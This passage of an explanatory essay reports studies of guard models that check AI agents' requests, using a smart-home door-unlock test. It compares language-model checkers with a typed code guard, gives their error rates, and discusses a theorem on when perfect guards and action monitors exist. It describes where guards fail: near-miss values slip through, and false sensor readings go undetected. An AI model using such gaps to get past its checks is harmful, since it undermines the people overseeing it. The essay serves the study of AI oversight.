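*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a separate guard model, which Hong and colleagues did not do. It uses a smart-home system in which one AI agent asks another to unlock the front door. The policy has seven conditions. For example, the permission must cover this agent and this door, and a phone, camera or button must have detected the resident in the last 30 seconds.

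In one set-up, the guard was a separate language model that read the policy in prose, the current state of the home and the request, then answered "allow" or "deny". In the other, a small program called a typed guard checked the same conditions. Each condition specifies a piece of data, a comparison and a value of a fixed type, such as a number or a list. The program denies the request if the data is missing or has the wrong type. It never reads the text of the message, so a false claim that the resident is home can't influence it.

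| Checker | Unauthorised requests allowed | Authorised requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 4.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 31B, with reasoning | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 27B, with reasoning | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 47.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8% | 1.7% |
| Average of the six | 17.8% | 8.6% |
| Typed guard | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Mistral and Llama account for most of the 18% average, and the other four checkers average 4.6%. All six were compressed general-purpose models, so a larger model or a trained guard might do better. Even the best checker allowed three of 120 unauthorised requests, which is a lot for a system that controls access. With random sampling, Mistral's verdict changed between runs in 9 of 60 unauthorised cases.

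The checkers accepted near misses three to five times as often as clearly wrong values. Some of these acceptances are plain errors, such as accepting a 31-second-old reading when the limit is 30. Others resemble the dispute between Hart and Fuller. If the policy lists "phone" and the data contains "Phone", a person would probably treat them as the same, but the typed guard rejects the request and the test counts the rejection as correct. Exact matching is sensible for security, since an attacker could exploit a loose match, but it makes the test count any reading by purpose as a failure.

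### Where the interpretation goes

Turning a rule into code still requires interpretation, but it happens when someone writes the program. The lock's original safety rule was to confirm that the resident is home. The program checks for a recent signal from a phone, camera or button, so it could open the door when the resident has gone out and left the phone behind.

Zhan and colleagues accept that a typed guard can't detect false sensor readings or a badly written policy. When they removed the two conditions about the resident's presence, the guard admitted all 24 requests that those conditions should have stopped.

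Moving the interpretation still has a large advantage, because people can inspect and test the program before anyone depends on it. Language models can also help write it. The six models each translated five prose policies into code, and 28 of the 30 translations were correct at the first attempt, the other two after one round of feedback. Mistral, the worst of the checkers, got all five right the first time. But these policies were already precise, so the result doesn't show that a model can turn a vague word like "credible" into code.

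Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that their methods couldn't enforce:

- **Tone and style**, such as remaining neutral.
- **Not making things up**, which requires comparing free text with its sources.
- **Following a procedure in conversation**, such as asking for the customer's details before the travel plans.
- **Common-sense judgement**, such as deciding whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

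Some vague rules become enforceable if the operator changes them. The airline's policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but a customer who writes "I want you to pay for my hotel" has also asked for compensation and wouldn't get it.

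A forum could similarly replace part of its harassment rule with a ban on messaging anyone who has blocked you. That would stop some repeated contact but not a cruel first message, so the forum would still need a guard or a person to apply the rest of the rule. The two designs work best together, with code for the conditions it can check and a guard for those that need judgement.

### When a perfect guard is possible

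In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a guard to block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and assume that the guarded model could produce any text of finite length. Under these assumptions, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given text is forbidden.

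One direction of the proof is simple, because such an algorithm can serve as the guard. For the other direction, if a perfect guard exists, the required algorithm can search through all possible prompts and random choices until the model produces the given text, then use the guard's verdict to decide whether that text is forbidden. The search must end, because the model can produce every text.

If a policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could list and correct them to produce a perfect guard, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

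A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on every computer program that would ever perform a harmful action is not. A program can run for any length of time before it acts, and no algorithm can predict in every case whether it will.

The theorem is less relevant to ordinary use. Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many texts, and a perfect guard for those texts exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, because the infinitely many texts a guard gets wrong may be ones that hardly anyone will ever write.

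Amer and colleagues also prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. This result favours checking actions over judging text. The monitor only has to recognise a forbidden action when a program attempts it, not predict what the program will do. The typed guard on the front door works this way.

Vagueness is a separate problem from undecidability. The theorem starts from a fixed set of forbidden texts, but "credible threats" doesn't define one until someone decides whether it covers posts like the one about the quiet street. Even if a guard enforced that decision perfectly, the forum could have made the wrong decision.
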